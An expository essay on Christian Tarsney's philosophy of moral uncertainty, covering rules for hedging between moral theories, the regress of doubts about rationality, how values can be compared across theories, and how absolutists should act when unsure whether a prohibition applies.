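# Christian Tarsney on Moral Uncertainty and Comparing Value Across Moral Theories

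## Why should doubt about morality affect what it is rational to do?

Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about basic moral principles, not facts. Someone deciding whether to eat chicken may be unsure whether chickens feel pain as people do, or whether buying one fewer chicken changes how many a farmer raises. Learning more biology or economics could settle those doubts. But she may also be unsure whether an animal's suffering matters morally at all, and she could still be unsure even if she knew every fact about chickens. Jansenist and Jesuit theologians argued in the seventeenth century over how much moral risk a person may take, but modern philosophers paid little attention to the general question of how to act under moral uncertainty until Ted Lockhart published *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences* in 2000.

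Christian Tarsney, a philosopher at the University of Toronto, has worked on this question since his doctorate. Much of the material in his 2017 University of Maryland dissertation, *Rationality and Moral Risk: A Moderate Defense of Hedging*, also appears in later papers. The fifth chapter, on comparing value between theories, and an appendix on absolute prohibitions both correspond to articles published in 2018. In 2021 he returned to a problem from the sixth chapter, how to treat theories that differ in form, and in 2024 he reworked the seventh chapter as *Metanormative Regress*. That paper still refers readers to the dissertation's second and third chapters for the basic case that moral doubt matters.

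### Four rules and one donation

A credence is a degree of belief in a claim, from 0 to 1. The choiceworthiness of an option is the strength of the all-things-considered reasons to choose it. To hedge morally is to let a choice depend on both how likely each moral theory is and how much is at stake if it is true. In Tarsney's example, a woman has promised a friend that she will give money to a high school reunion fund. She has a credence of 0.8 that the promise binds her, though only weakly, and a credence of 0.2 that she has a far more serious obligation to send the money to the charity GiveDirectly instead. If she hedges, she may give to GiveDirectly because that obligation, though less likely, would be much stronger.

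With only two theories, some of the rival rules coincide. So suppose she could also give to an animal charity and divides her credence among four theories (the numbers are invented).

| Moral theory | Credence | Reunion fund | GiveDirectly | Animal charity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promises come first | 0.40 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Every person's welfare counts equally | 0.25 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| The worst-off people have priority | 0.25 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
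| Animals' welfare counts alongside people's | 0.10 | 0 | 20 | 200 |
| Expected choiceworthiness | | 4 | 12 | 20 |

Under My Favourite Theory, she acts on the single theory she finds most probable and pays into the reunion fund. Under My Favourite Option, she chooses the option most likely to be permissible and gives to GiveDirectly, which has a 0.5 chance of being the right choice, against 0.4 for the fund. To maximise expected choiceworthiness, she multiplies each value by the credence beside it, adds up the columns, and gives to the animal charity, which has the highest total. First-order externalists, including Brian Weatherson, Elizabeth Harman and Brian Hedden, think she ought to do what the true moral theory requires, whatever she believes about it.

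The table also shows a weakness in My Favourite Theory. If we count the two theories about human welfare as versions of one theory, the combined theory has a credence of 0.5, and the rule now favours GiveDirectly although nothing in the woman's outlook has changed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, which Tarsney co-wrote, gives a different objection: under this rule, someone with 49% credence that the members of a certain species have moral standing could do them massive harm for a very slight human benefit. Johan Gustafsson, who had defended the rule in 2014, gave it up in 2022 because it can lead to sequences of choices that are worse in expectation on every theory the agent takes seriously. Maximising expected choiceworthiness is also awkward, because a theory with credence 0.1 determines the result in the last column by having large numbers.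 It also requires a common scale for all four theories, and whether one exists is a hard question.

### From belief to action

In an example Tarsney takes from Bernard Williams, someone who wants a gin picks up a glass of petrol, believing it is gin. The facts give her an objective reason not to drink, but her belief gives her a subjective reason to drink, and drinking is the rational thing to do. Tarsney argues that moral beliefs also supply subjective reasons, and so affect what it is rational to do. He does not claim that they change what is right or whom we may blame.

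His first argument starts from the enkratic principle, which in its simplest form is that rationality requires you to do whatever you believe you objectively ought to do. Ralph Wedgwood showed that this is too simple. Suppose someone is 99.9% confident that an act will save one life, but sees a 0.1% risk that it will kill a million people, and she could instead do something of no moral consequence. She believes the act will turn out best, and so believes she objectively ought to perform it. But its expected toll is a thousand deaths against one life saved. Wedgwood therefore recasts the principle as a requirement to maximise expected choiceworthiness.

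At this stage, Tarsney needs only the much weaker claim that someone who justifiably believes she ought to do something is rationally required to do it, unless the possibility that she is wrong provides reasons strong enough to defeat that requirement. Believing that one is morally required to act is believing that one ought to act. If rationality can require a person to follow that belief, the belief must give her a reason, and she still has that reason when something else outweighs it. So moral beliefs bear on what it is rational to do, which first-order externalists deny.

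The main alternative to any version of the enkratic principle is the view Tarsney calls Humean, on which being rational means satisfying one's desires. His test case is Simon, a would-be ascetic who believes that fasting in the desert is better but that endless partying would satisfy his desires more. Tarsney thinks fasting fits Simon's whole state of mind better, because Simon could justify fasting to himself but not partying. I doubt this will persuade many convinced Humeans. As a fallback, Tarsney argues that nearly everyone's moral judgements come with some motivation, so even a Humean should agree that they nearly always provide some reason to act.

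### The parallel with factual doubt

All this concerns full belief, but the woman with the donation does not fully believe any of her four theories. To address partial belief, Tarsney compares moral doubt with factual doubt. In a well-known case of Frank Jackson's, a doctor has three drugs. One will cure the patient almost completely. Another is a perfect cure and the third is a deadly poison, but the doctor cannot tell which of these two is which. She should obviously prescribe the partial cure, though she is certain that it is not the best drug.

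In Tarsney's moral version of the case, a newly elected World Dictator for Life divides her credence evenly between the view that pleasure is what matters and the view that the development of human excellence is. A Spartan regime would yield 100 units of excellence per person and no net pleasure. Life inside pleasure machines would yield 100 units of pleasure and no excellence. A free society with a strong safety net would yield 95 of each. The dictator knows that the free society is not best on either view. Tarsney expects that nearly anybody in her position would choose it anyway and regard the choice as guided by reasons. Neither My Favourite Theory nor My Favourite Option can produce that choice, since the free society has no chance of being best.

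He adds that the usual explanations of the doctor's caution also apply to the dictator. If "ought" implies "can", there is no point in requiring the doctor to prescribe whichever drug is in fact best, since she could comply only by luck, and the same is true of the dictator's choice. Options can also fall short of the best by a little or a lot, so someone who aims at moral value without knowing what it consists in has reason to avoid options that might fall far short.

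The parallel is good, though an externalist can resist it. The doctor can't work out which drug is the poison just by thinking, but it may be possible to discover moral truths that way. The dictator case is also flawed because, as Tarsney admits in a footnote, readers' moral views may influence their verdict about rationality. Most readers presumably favour free societies already. Strictly, the parallel supports only the claim that a partial moral belief gives some reason, which grows with the credence. Tarsney accepts that this leaves room for rules other than maximising expected choiceworthiness.

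### Fetishism and blame

Weatherson holds that a mere probability that eating meat is wrong should not change what anyone does. He argues that a person who gives up meat because it might be wrong is motivated by a concern to avoid wrongdoing as such, not by concern for the cow. Following Michael Smith, he calls this moral fetishism and considers it a vice. The idea goes back to Williams's example of a man who sees his wife and a stranger drowning, and who has "one thought too many" if he consults morality before saving his wife.

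Tarsney finds these intuitions "paper thin". A person can act from moral concern without consciously thinking about it, just as a pilot can run through preflight checks out of concern for the passengers without thinking of them at every dial. And someone who returns an over-generous tax refund because it was the right thing to do seems admirable. His better reply, which builds on Andrew Sepielli and Jamie Dreier, is that hedging does not require the suspect motive. A diner may pass up a steak out of concern for the cow, while unsure whether the cow's suffering matters. Or she may want to care about whatever matters, come to suspect that animal suffering does, and so cultivate a direct concern for animals that then motivates her.

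Tarsney also points to a problem with Weatherson's position. If a good person is motivated by what in fact matters, regardless of what she thinks matters, then a utilitarian who mistakenly converts to Kant's ethics should feel no new motivation to tell the truth, which is hard to believe of a conscientious person.

Harman argues that moral beliefs are irrelevant to what a person subjectively ought to do. If they were relevant, she says, acting on a justified but false moral belief would excuse wrongdoing, and it does not. In her example, we still blame Max, who works for a Mafia family, even though he sincerely believes that loyalty obliges him to kill innocent people for the family's financial interests.

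Tarsney rejects both steps. Max's belief is so repugnant that readers can hardly take seriously the stipulation that it is justified. Tarsney compares him with Colonel Mikavitch, a character of Samuel Kerstein's, who poisons herself so that she cannot reveal under torture where several families are hiding. Suppose that she has made a subtle error in applying Kant's test, and that suicide is wrong even here. Her honest mistake seems to make her less blameworthy, and one such case is enough to refute the claim that false moral beliefs never excuse. This reply answers one intuition with another. Tarsney's stronger reply is that a person may act rationally on a false morality and still, by bad moral luck, deserve blame. If so, Harman could be right about Max and Tarsney's thesis could still be true.

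### Doubting the rule itself

Suppose the woman with the donation is persuaded and decides to maximise expected choiceworthiness, but she also gives some credence to My Favourite Theory. If doubt about moral theories should affect her choice, then presumably so should doubt about the rule for handling that doubt. She then needs another rule for choosing between rules, which she can also doubt, and so on without end.

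Weatherson thinks this regress sinks the whole project. Tarsney aims it at a narrower target, internalism, the view that a norm's hold on people always depends on their beliefs about norms. His argument runs as follows:

1. An option is rationally permissible only if some true norm that applies to the agent permits it.
2. If internalism is true, an agent with any credence in a rival norm that forbids the option needs a norm one level up to settle the matter.
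3. A reasonable agent has some credence in a forbidding norm at every level.
4. So, if internalism is true, nothing she could do is ever rationally permissible.

Since the last claim is absurd, at least one norm must bind people whatever they believe about it. This is the general form of normative externalism, and it does not yet support the first-order version. Tarsney states the argument for idealised agents whose reasoning takes no time or effort. He extends it to ordinary people by arguing that their rational choices should approach the ideal agent's as their limits on reasoning relax.

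Internalists have tried to avoid this problem. Philip Trammell proved in 2021 that the verdicts of successive levels converge under certain conditions. One is that each norm places an option's value strictly between the highest and lowest values it received one level down, unless those are equal. My Favourite Theory violates this condition, so the proof does not cover anyone who gives it credence. Sepielli suggests that people may act on a norm while their doubt about it stays in the background, as a guitarist plays a chord without wondering about the strings. But not feeling a doubt is a poor reason to ignore it, and Sepielli concedes that the moral risk remains.

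Tarsney's solution is that exactly one norm, the enkratic principle, binds people regardless of what they believe. As a definite example, he formulates it as maximising expected choiceworthiness. Suppose the donor becomes convinced that My Favourite Theory is the correct account of rationality. Neither her beliefs about what each gift is worth nor the sums in the table have changed, so rationality still requires her to choose the animal charity, and she is mistaken about what it requires.

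Ignoring people's beliefs about what rationality requires looks like special pleading, because the case for hedging was that people should respond to their own normative beliefs, and these are normative beliefs too. Tarsney answers that rationality consists in responding to beliefs about what one's options are worth, so this conception already excludes beliefs about what rationality requires. He adds that any general theory of rationality applies even to people who reject it. To avoid that, an internalist would have to hold that nobody can be wrong about what rationality demands of them, and then it is hard to see what beliefs about rationality would be about.

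Tarsney uses a case from Abelard Podgorski to argue against first-order externalism, the view that the exempt norm is instead the true moral theory. An agent gives equal credence to two theories. A safe option is worth 0 on both. A gamble has two equally likely outcomes, worth 1 and −2 on one theory, and −2 and 1 on the other. The gamble's expected value is −0.5 on each theory, so first-order externalism requires the safe option. Now suppose she also knows that, whichever theory is true, the gamble will have the outcome worth 1 on that theory. The gamble is then certain to be better, but first-order externalism still requires her to refuse it. Maximising expected choiceworthiness correctly favours the gamble. The link between moral truth and the gamble's outcome is peculiar, but the case only has to be possible. Tarsney calls the objection "all but decisive", though he notes that Robinson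 (2022) disagrees.

So the exemption is principled, but it is less clear how much the exempt norm may contain. Someone who is certain which option is best and chooses another is very plausibly irrational by definition. But Tarsney also thinks that people should almost never be certain about such things, so a norm that covered only cases of certainty would hardly ever apply. The norm has to settle every choice to stop the regress. Maximising expected choiceworthiness does that by imposing a neutral attitude to risk, but Tarsney doubts in the dissertation that neutrality is part of what rationality means.

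Tarsney leans towards a weaker rule, which forbids an option only if some alternative is at least as likely to reach any given level of choiceworthiness and more likely to reach at least one. This rule is easier to accept as part of what rationality means, but there are many options it doesn't forbid. It ends the regress only if we also stipulate that every option it doesn't forbid is permissible, and someone who doubts that stipulation can reasonably ask why their doubt should be ignored.

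## When can the values of rival moral theories be compared?

The sums in the donation example make sense only if the 10 for keeping a promise and the 20 for helping a stranger are on a common scale, even though they come from different theories. Tarsney, in *Intertheoretic Value Comparison* (2018), gives a case where it is hard to believe that any such scale exists. Someone can kill one person to save five. She has a credence of 0.5 in classical utilitarianism, on which she should kill the one, and 0.5 in a theory that absolutely forbids killing the innocent. To hedge, she has to know how the value of saving a life on the first theory compares with the wrongness of killing on the second. If the right answer were that she should kill the one only to save at least seven, it is hard to see what would make seven the correct number rather than six or twelve.

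Several philosophers, including Edward Gracely, Ittay Nissan-Rozen and Brian Hedden, raise this as an objection to hedging in general. Tarsney argues that comparisons between theories are sometimes possible and that this is enough to defeat the objection, though he does not claim to solve the case.

### Four attempts at a common scale

Ted Lockhart proposed that in each choice we treat the gap in value between the best and worst available options as equally large on every theory. But the available options change from one choice to the next, so the rate at which his rule converts one theory's values into another's changes too. Andrew Sepielli showed that someone who follows this rule may knowingly take a course of action that is worse than some alternative on every theory she gives any credence.

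Sepielli looked for sets of options where two theories agree about the ratios between differences in value. If the gap in value between A and B is twice the gap between B and C on both theories, he took each gap to be the same size on both. But two theories may agree about the ratios in several sets of options, and these sets may imply different exchange rates between the theories. Sepielli abandoned the proposal for this reason in 2010, and William MacAskill raised the same objection in 2014.

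Jacob Ross suggested using our judgments about what a morally uncertain person should do to infer how her theories compare. For example, if we are sure that she should kill one person to save a million but not to save two, we have learned something about that comparison. Tarsney objects that we would still have no idea why the theories compare that way, and critics of hedging doubt that any explanation exists.

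MacAskill's own method is to normalise theories by their variance, the average squared distance of a theory's values for the options from their mean. He rescales the values so that every theory has the same variance, which prevents a theory from gaining extra influence by using large numbers. MacAskill recommends this method where there is no other basis for comparison. *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), his book with Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord, has a chapter on it under the name "variance voting".

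Tarsney gives a counterexample in *Vive la Différence?* (2021). Someone divides her credence among ten theories and has ten options. Nine are reasonable, and the tenth is the worst on every theory. The tenth option's shortfall from the best option is about 10 times the second-worst option's shortfall on five of the theories, and about 10 billion times on the other five. Because the tenth option's extreme value dominates the variance, after rescaling the best and second-worst options differ by about a third of a unit on the first five theories and about a third of a billionth of a unit on the others. The first five theories therefore determine which reasonable option she takes, merely because the theories disagree about how bad the tenth option is, which she was never going to choose.

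MacAskill could avoid this by measuring variance over all possible options, not just the available ones. But it is doubtful that the variance would then be well defined.

### A shared value as the unit

These methods look at the shape of a theory's numbers, or at our verdicts about particular cases. Tarsney looks instead at what the theories are about. His main example is Clara, who is certain that consequentialism is true, that pleasure is good in itself and that pain is bad. She is unsure whether beauty also matters in itself. Let a hedon be some unit of pleasure, and let an aestheton be the amount of beauty that is worth as much as one hedon if beauty does matter. If p is her credence in hedonism, the expected value of an option O is:

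EV(O) = p · hedons(O) + (1 − p) · [hedons(O) + aesthetons(O)] = hedons(O) + (1 − p) · aesthetons(O)

Suppose p is 0.6. An option with 10 hedons and no beauty scores 10. An option with 7 hedons and 10 aesthetons scores 7 + 0.4 × 10 = 11, so Clara should choose it, even though hedonism is the more probable theory and ranks the first option higher. The exchange rate comes from the theory that values both goods, so she did not have to invent one.

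The method also works when no single good appears in all the theories. Suppose someone gives credence to a theory that values only pleasure, a theory that values only knowledge, and a theory that values both. The third theory links the other two. Tarsney adds in his dissertation that such links must be consistent. If a unit of pleasure is worth the same as a unit of beauty on one theory and a unit of knowledge on another, and none of these goods changes in value between theories, then a unit of beauty must be worth the same as a unit of knowledge on any theory that values both.

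Clara's formula assumes that a hedon is worth the same on both her theories. Tarsney describes a case where this assumption fails. Clara might think that if moral realism is true, only pleasure matters, and that if it is false, morality consists in pursuing whatever people happen to value in a distinctively moral way, which includes beauty. Her two theories would then give different accounts of what value is, so she would have no obvious reason to equate a hedon on one with a hedon on the other.

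A hedon's value could also differ between the theories by a known amount. Rebecca Stangl suggested to Tarsney that if pleasure matters because it contributes to a good life, then learning that beauty contributes too might make pleasure less important. Suppose that a hedon is worth half as much if beauty matters. The theories are still comparable, but in the example above the first option now scores 8 and the second 7.6, so Clara should choose pure pleasure after all. So the assumption of equal value needs a defence even when everyone accepts that the theories can be compared in some way.

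### When theories weigh the same things differently

Simone divides her credence between classical utilitarianism and a sufficientarian theory, on which the interests of people below some threshold of wellbeing count twice as much as those of people above it. This could mean that the badly off count for more than they do on utilitarianism, or that the well off count for less. Tarsney thinks this depends on why the theory weights their interests differently. The badly off count for more if the reason is that deprivation is bad beyond the suffering it causes, whereas the well off count for less if the reason is that people who have enough can no longer demand that others value their wellbeing equally.

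The sufficientarian theory may simply hold that the badly off count double, without explaining why. Even then, Tarsney thinks it plausible that the badly off count for at least as much as they do on utilitarianism, and that the well off count for no more than they do on utilitarianism. If r is the value of a benefit to the badly off on the sufficientarian theory divided by its value on utilitarianism, then 1 ≤ r ≤ 2.

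This settles many choices. Suppose Simone gives each theory a credence of 0.5 and can provide either 10 units of benefit to the badly off or some larger amount to the well off. Helping the badly off is worth 5 + 5r. If the well off would get 12 units, helping them is worth 6 + 3r, which is less than 5 + 5r for every r in the range. If they would get 14 units, helping them is worth 7 + 3.5r, and Simone should help the badly off only if r is greater than 4/3. Above 15 units, she should help the well off whatever r is.

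If Simone is merely unsure what r is, she can treat that as one more moral uncertainty. In his dissertation, Tarsney describes someone in a similar position who splits the second theory into a "high" version, on which the badly off count for more, and a "low" version, on which the well off count for less. If Simone finds the two versions equally likely, her expected r is 1.5, and she should help the badly off even when the alternative is 14 units for the well off.

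Sometimes, though, there may be no fact about r to be uncertain about. For theories that are precise but whose relation to each other is imprecise, Jennifer Rose Carr (2021), in *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons*, suggests using a set of common scales and applying a decision rule to the whole set. Under a permissive rule, Simone may choose any option that is best on at least one scale, so she may help either group when 14 units are at stake.

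A cautious rule, which picks the option with the best worst case, gives different recommendations here depending on an arbitrary choice about which theory's values to hold fixed. If we fix the utilitarian values and vary r, the worst cases are 10 for helping the badly off and 10.5 for helping the well off, so the rule recommends helping the well off. If we instead fix the sufficientarian values, counting a unit of benefit to the badly off as 1, the worst cases are 7.5 and 7, so the rule recommends helping the badly off.

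Clara can face the same problem. Suppose she thinks an hour with a great painting is equally likely to be worth four good meals or a quarter of one. The painting is worth 2.125 meals on average if she holds the value of a meal fixed, but a meal is worth 2.125 paintings on average if she holds the value of the painting fixed. Tarsney says that his method can handle any number of exchange rates, but this requires her to be certain how much pleasure is worth. If both values might vary, she has to hope that she can work out from her theories' explanations which one does, and Tarsney admits that there is no guarantee of this.

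### What could make an exchange rate correct?

James Hudson argued in 1989 that hedging is impossible even among consequentialist theories. In his example, an agent has a credence of 0.6 that only pleasure is good and 0.4 that only self-realisation is. One act would produce 10 hedons and 2 "reals", the units of self-realisation, and another would produce 9 hedons and 30 reals. The agent is sure that one of the two goods is worthless, so, Hudson argues, she is also sure that they have no common measure. She therefore can't weigh the one hedon she would give up by choosing the second act against the 28 reals she would gain, even though the trade looks attractive.

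Tarsney replies that an agent's credence in theories that value both goods, together with the rational requirement to maximise expected value where possible, can ground the comparison. Those theories may all be false, but they matter because she takes them seriously, and rationality depends on what she believes. In Hudson's case, the second act would have the higher expected value so long as a real is worth more than about a nineteenth of a hedon.

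Hudson's agent, however, has no credence in any mixed theory. Tarsney can say that she should have some, since he thinks a rational person should rarely if ever rule out a moral view completely. But then a theory she finds extremely improbable may set the exchange rate between two theories she finds plausible. The improbable theory adds almost nothing to the expected value of either act, but it may determine which act is better.

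Nissan-Rozen argues more generally against comparison, holding that a theory's value scale merely represents the theory's ranking of risky options. Such a ranking leaves the unit and the zero point open, so there is no fact about whether a unit on one theory equals a unit on another. Tarsney answers that utilitarians typically start with amounts of pleasure and derive the ranking from them. Nissan-Rozen's argument would also imply, if applied to people's preferences, that one person's slow, agonising death is not a greater harm than another person's mild itch.

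Tarsney leaves it to metaphysicians to explain fully what makes a hedon worth the same on both of Clara's theories, but he argues that we already accept similar claims in cases of factual doubt. Bob, a convinced utilitarian, does not know whether pressing a red button will save five people or kill ten. To calculate the expected value of pressing it, he must assume that a hedon is worth the same in either case, and nobody finds this assumption mysterious.

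Tarsney adds a case about arithmetic to answer the objection that Bob is comparing possible states of the world, whereas basic moral truths, if true at all, could not have been otherwise. Frederick, a six-year-old utilitarian, sees a runaway trolley that will kill 65 people. If he diverts it, it will set off explosives beside a marching band standing nine wide and eight deep. He remembers only that 9 × 8 is either 63 or 72. The average is 67.5, which is more than 65, so he should leave the trolley alone. His reasoning assumes that a life is worth the same whichever answer is right, even though one of the answers is impossible.

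The arithmetic case answers the objection about necessity, but it does not show that Clara's theories must agree about pleasure. The size of a marching band has no bearing on what a life is worth, while the value of beauty might affect the value of pleasure. Tarsney treats independence as the default and asks those who reject it to give a reason. He points out that anyone who thinks two theories' values are incomparable must also explain what makes them incomparable.

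Constructivists about these comparisons deny that exchange rates exist independently of morally uncertain people. On their view, an exchange rate is whatever results when someone deliberates ideally about what to do given her uncertainty. This turns Ross's method into an account of what the comparisons are, and it could extend to utilitarianism and Kantianism, which Tarsney's shared-content method may not cover. Clara could accept the account and keep her formula. But someone who has no idea what to do about the one and the five could not use the exchange rate to decide, because she would have to settle what to do first.

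### Doubt without theories

In an earlier paper, *Normative Uncertainty without Theories* (2020), Carr proposed leaving theories out. An uncertain person can instead divide her credence among hypotheses about how much her options are worth. Eating a fish might be fine, slightly wrong, or monstrous. Carr defines these hypotheses in relation to one another, so they share a scale from the start.

Ron Aboodi (2022), in *Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparison*, replies that she still has to be justified in putting them on one scale. He imagines a man who wonders whether to eat fish because he cannot decide between the philosophers W. D. Ross and Peter Singer. The man finds a manuscript in which Ross endorses one value function and a blog in which Singer endorses another. He can consider the two functions without the theories, but he has no reason to think the functions use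 the same unit.

Aboodi contrasts him with Inti, whose doubt comes from her own conflicting intuitions. If animal suffering is negligible, she rates eating the fish at 1 and going without at −1. If animal suffering matters as much as human suffering, going without is still −1, since her disappointment is no worse, but eating the fish is −6. If she gives the two hypotheses equal credence, eating the fish has an expected value of −2.5 and going without has an expected value of −1, so she should go without. She can compare the hypotheses because she built both with the same unit, and she could still compare them if she called them theories.

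This suggests that comparability depends partly on how a person acquired her doubts. Aboodi recommends that Tarsney count an agreement between theories only where the person's own evidence supports it. The dissertation already comes close to this, since it bases Clara's comparison on what she has reason to believe about pleasure.

### Hedging within a class

Tarsney uses the term "comparability class" for a group of theories that share enough content for their values to be compared. Consequentialist theories that agree about pleasure can form one. He thinks theories with absolute prohibitions can also form one if they agree on how probable a violation must be before an act is forbidden. He concedes that such classes may be "few, small, and far between".

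Tarsney argues that incomparability in some cases is no reason to give up hedging in all of them. A person who is certain of her moral theory may still think that duties to country and family are incomparable, and so find no uniquely rational choice between volunteering for a defensive war and staying with a sick relative. Nobody concludes from this that investors should stop maximising expected returns. If we need special rules for incomparable values, they should apply wherever values are incomparable, whether the doubt is moral or factual. This is a good answer to the claim that hedging is never possible, but it leaves open how often it is possible. In later work with Harvey Lederman and Dean Spears, Tarsney has argued against incomparability itself. But even if some comparison must always hold, a person who can save five people by killing one would not learn from this which one holds.

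MacAskill has also pointed out that if Clara has any credence, however small, that her theories are incomparable, the expected value of her options is undefined. Tarsney responds that tiny chances of infinite good and infinite harm cause the same problem in ordinary decisions, so decision theorists need a general remedy anyway. He accepts that such a remedy would not help someone with substantial credence in incomparability, such as Ella, who is torn between utilitarianism and Nietzschean perfectionism, on which she should perfect herself. She also has some credence in a theory that values both happiness and self-perfection, but if that theory treats them as incomparable, she can't use it to set an exchange rate between them.

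For people whose credence spans several classes, Tarsney tentatively suggests hedging within each class and then acting on the most probable class. Suppose someone can kill one person to save five, and has a credence of 0.3 in hedonism, 0.25 in a consequentialist theory that also values beauty, and 0.45 in an absolute ban on killing. Under My Favourite Theory she follows the ban. Under Tarsney's suggestion she kills the one, because the two consequentialist theories form a class with a combined credence of 0.55. The suggestion depends less than My Favourite Theory on how finely we divide theories, but it gives no weight to her 0.45 credence that the killing is gravely wrong. In *Vive la Différence?*, Tarsney himself calls acting on a favourite class "more than a little ad hoc".

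Guessing also seems wrong in some cases where the theories belong to different classes. Suppose that pushing someone in front of a trolley would save one other life and prevent $1000 of damage to a third person's car. Surely the killing is more wrong on Kant's theory than sparing the car is valuable on utilitarianism. Tarsney uses this case to show the appeal of methods like MacAskill's, and leaves open that some such method may work.

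Bargaining methods don't require comparing values across theories. They treat a choice as a negotiation between imaginary delegates, one for each theory, whose bargaining power depends on the decision-maker's credence in their theory. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) take up this approach in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*. In a standard version based on John Nash's work, we calculate how much each delegate gains from an option compared with the outcome if there is no deal. We then raise each gain to the power of the credence in that delegate's theory, multiply the results, and choose the option with the highest product. Multiplying all of one theory's values by a thousand changes every product by the same factor, so the choice stays the same.

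Suppose a donor has a credence of 0.6 that only one charity's work matters and 0.4 that only another's does. If value rises in proportion to money and the charities get nothing without a deal, bargaining gives them 60% and 40% of her budget. The split would be the same if she thought the second charity's work, should it matter, was a thousand times as important as the first's. Someone with no common scale cannot make that comparison, but someone like Clara can, and bargaining would ignore the differences in stakes that made hedging attractive to her.

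## What should a believer in absolute prohibitions do when unsure whether one applies?

Someone who is certain which moral theory is true may still be unable to calculate expected values if that theory contains absolute constraints. An absolute constraint, such as a ban on killing innocent people, forbids or requires a type of act whatever the consequences. In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists* (2018), Tarsney asks what a believer in such constraints should do when she can't tell whether one applies.

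In Tarsney's main example, a man has tickets to a game but vaguely remembers promising his friend Petunia that he would help paint her house at the same time. He can't reach her to ask. He is certain that people must always keep valid promises. In another version, he knows he agreed to help, but he was in hospital on a strong painkiller at the time, and he doubts that a promise made in that state is binding. His doubt is about a fact in the first version and a moral principle in the second, but Tarsney calls both "moral uncertainty" in this paper and gives the same answer for both.

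### Infinite wrongs and arbitrary cut-offs

Tarsney borrows a model from Mark Colyvan, Damian Cox and Katie Steele that assigns −∞ to violating an absolute constraint, +∞ to fulfilling one, and a finite value to everything else. The infinities only represent the idea that no amount of fun at the game could outweigh a duty, so using the model doesn't require believing that a broken promise is infinitely bad.

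But infinite values make expected values useless. A one-in-a-billion chance of −∞ contributes −∞ to the total, so an option with a minute risk of wrongdoing scores as badly as one that is certainly wrong. And if every option has some chance of fulfilling a duty and some chance of violating one, which seems likely, every option's sum includes both +∞ and −∞ and is undefined. A rational person could avoid this by giving no credence to infinite values, but Tarsney sees no independent reason why she should.

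Several philosophers have suggested instead that an act is impermissible if the probability that it violates a constraint is above some threshold. This avoids two unworkable extremes. If the man could go to the game only when certain that he had made no promise, he could hardly ever do anything. If any chance that he had made no promise were enough, the duty to keep promises would hardly ever restrict him. But it is hard to see why he may go if the chance of breaking a promise is 0.27 but not if it is 0.28, or how anyone could find out where the threshold is. Frank Jackson and Michael Smith, and separately Michael Huemer, concluded that risk is a fatal problem for absolutism.

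### A threshold from dominance

Tarsney derives a threshold from stochastic dominance, a principle that does not itself concern constraints. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of choiceworthiness, and more likely to reach at least one level. Suppose someone can have one of two free tickets for the toss of a fair coin. The heads ticket pays $1 on heads, and the tails ticket pays $2 on tails. The tails ticket dominates, even though the heads ticket turns out better if the coin lands heads, because both have a 0.5 chance of paying at least $1 and only the tails ticket can pay $2.

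Tarsney holds that it is irrational to choose a dominated option. The heads ticket is dominated because the tails ticket is at least as likely to pay any given amount or more. The rule against choosing dominated options is the weaker rule that he considered as a way to end the regress of doubts about rationality. It compares the probabilities of reaching each level of value and never multiplies a probability by a value, so it still works when some values are infinite.

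Suppose that if the man made no promise, the game is worth 20 to him and painting is worth 5. If he did promise, painting is worth +∞ and the game is worth −∞. Let p be the probability that he promised. The table gives the probability that each option is worth at least a given amount.

| | −∞ | +5 | +20 | +∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painting, p = 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Game, p = 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
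| Painting, p = 0.49 | 1 | 1 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Game, p = 0.49 | 1 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0 |

When p is 0.5, painting is at least as likely as the game to reach every level, and more likely to reach two of them, so he must paint. When p is 0.49, the game has a better chance than painting does of being worth at least 20, so painting no longer dominates. The game doesn't dominate painting either, so he may do either. In general, painting dominates if p is at least 1 − p, which means at least 0.5.

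Catholic theologians used the term "probabiliorism" for the view that a morally risky act is permissible only if it is more likely than not to be innocent. In cases like this one, where one option is certainly permissible and the other is more attractive but may be wrong, dominance requires an absolutist to be at least that strict.

The threshold falls if the man is also unsure that he would enjoy the game. Let q be the chance that his team loses, in which case the afternoon is worth −10. The game is now worth 20 only if he made no promise and his team wins, which has a probability of (1 − p)(1 − q). Painting dominates if p is at least as large as this, or:

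p ≥ (1 − q) / (2 − q)

Tarsney sets q at 1/3, which gives a threshold of 0.4. At that threshold, if there was no promise, the game is still better on average, with a value of 10 compared with 5 for painting. The threshold depends on how likely the game is to be better than painting, not on how much better it might be, so it would stay at 0.4 even if the tickets were worth 20,000.

The derivation also needs both infinities. If keeping a promise merely avoided a wrong, painting would be worth 5 whether or not he had promised. Since the game might be worth 20, painting would then dominate only if he were certain that he had promised. It is fairly natural to think of keeping a promise as an achievement of great moral worth, but much less natural to think of refraining from killing that way, so the argument is less convincing for prohibitions than for the positive duty in Tarsney's example.

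### White lies and wrongful convictions

The same threshold applies to every constraint, however serious. It may be acceptable to run a 0.49 risk of telling a white lie, but a judge who passes a sentence with a 0.49 chance of punishing an innocent person seems to do something terrible.

Tarsney replies that dominance sets only a lower bound. An absolutist must at least think an act is more likely than not to be innocent before doing it, and she can add stricter principles for graver wrongs. This is true, but she would then have to say where the stricter thresholds come from, which the appeal to dominance was supposed to explain. Tarsney also can't easily use this reply himself, because he tentatively believes, as he says in a footnote, that avoiding dominated options is the only requirement of rational choice.

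He also suggests that absolutists can use ordinary consequentialist reasoning when the risk is below the threshold, so that the results are no worse than those of the best form of consequentialism. That will not reassure many absolutists, who typically hold their view because they think consequentialists are too ready to punish the innocent. Tarsney concedes that the objection will be hard to overcome fully. If the force of a constraint depends on both its seriousness and the probability of violating it, the obvious next step is to multiply the two, which returns the absolutist to using expected values.

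### What uncertainty about everything else does to the threshold

Dominance alone may yield stricter thresholds. In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney (2020) studies choices made under background uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about sources of value that the choice doesn't affect. He proves that, with enough background uncertainty, an option with higher expected choiceworthiness dominates even rivals it would not otherwise dominate. This is harder to achieve when the option's advantage depends on a tiny probability of an enormous payoff.

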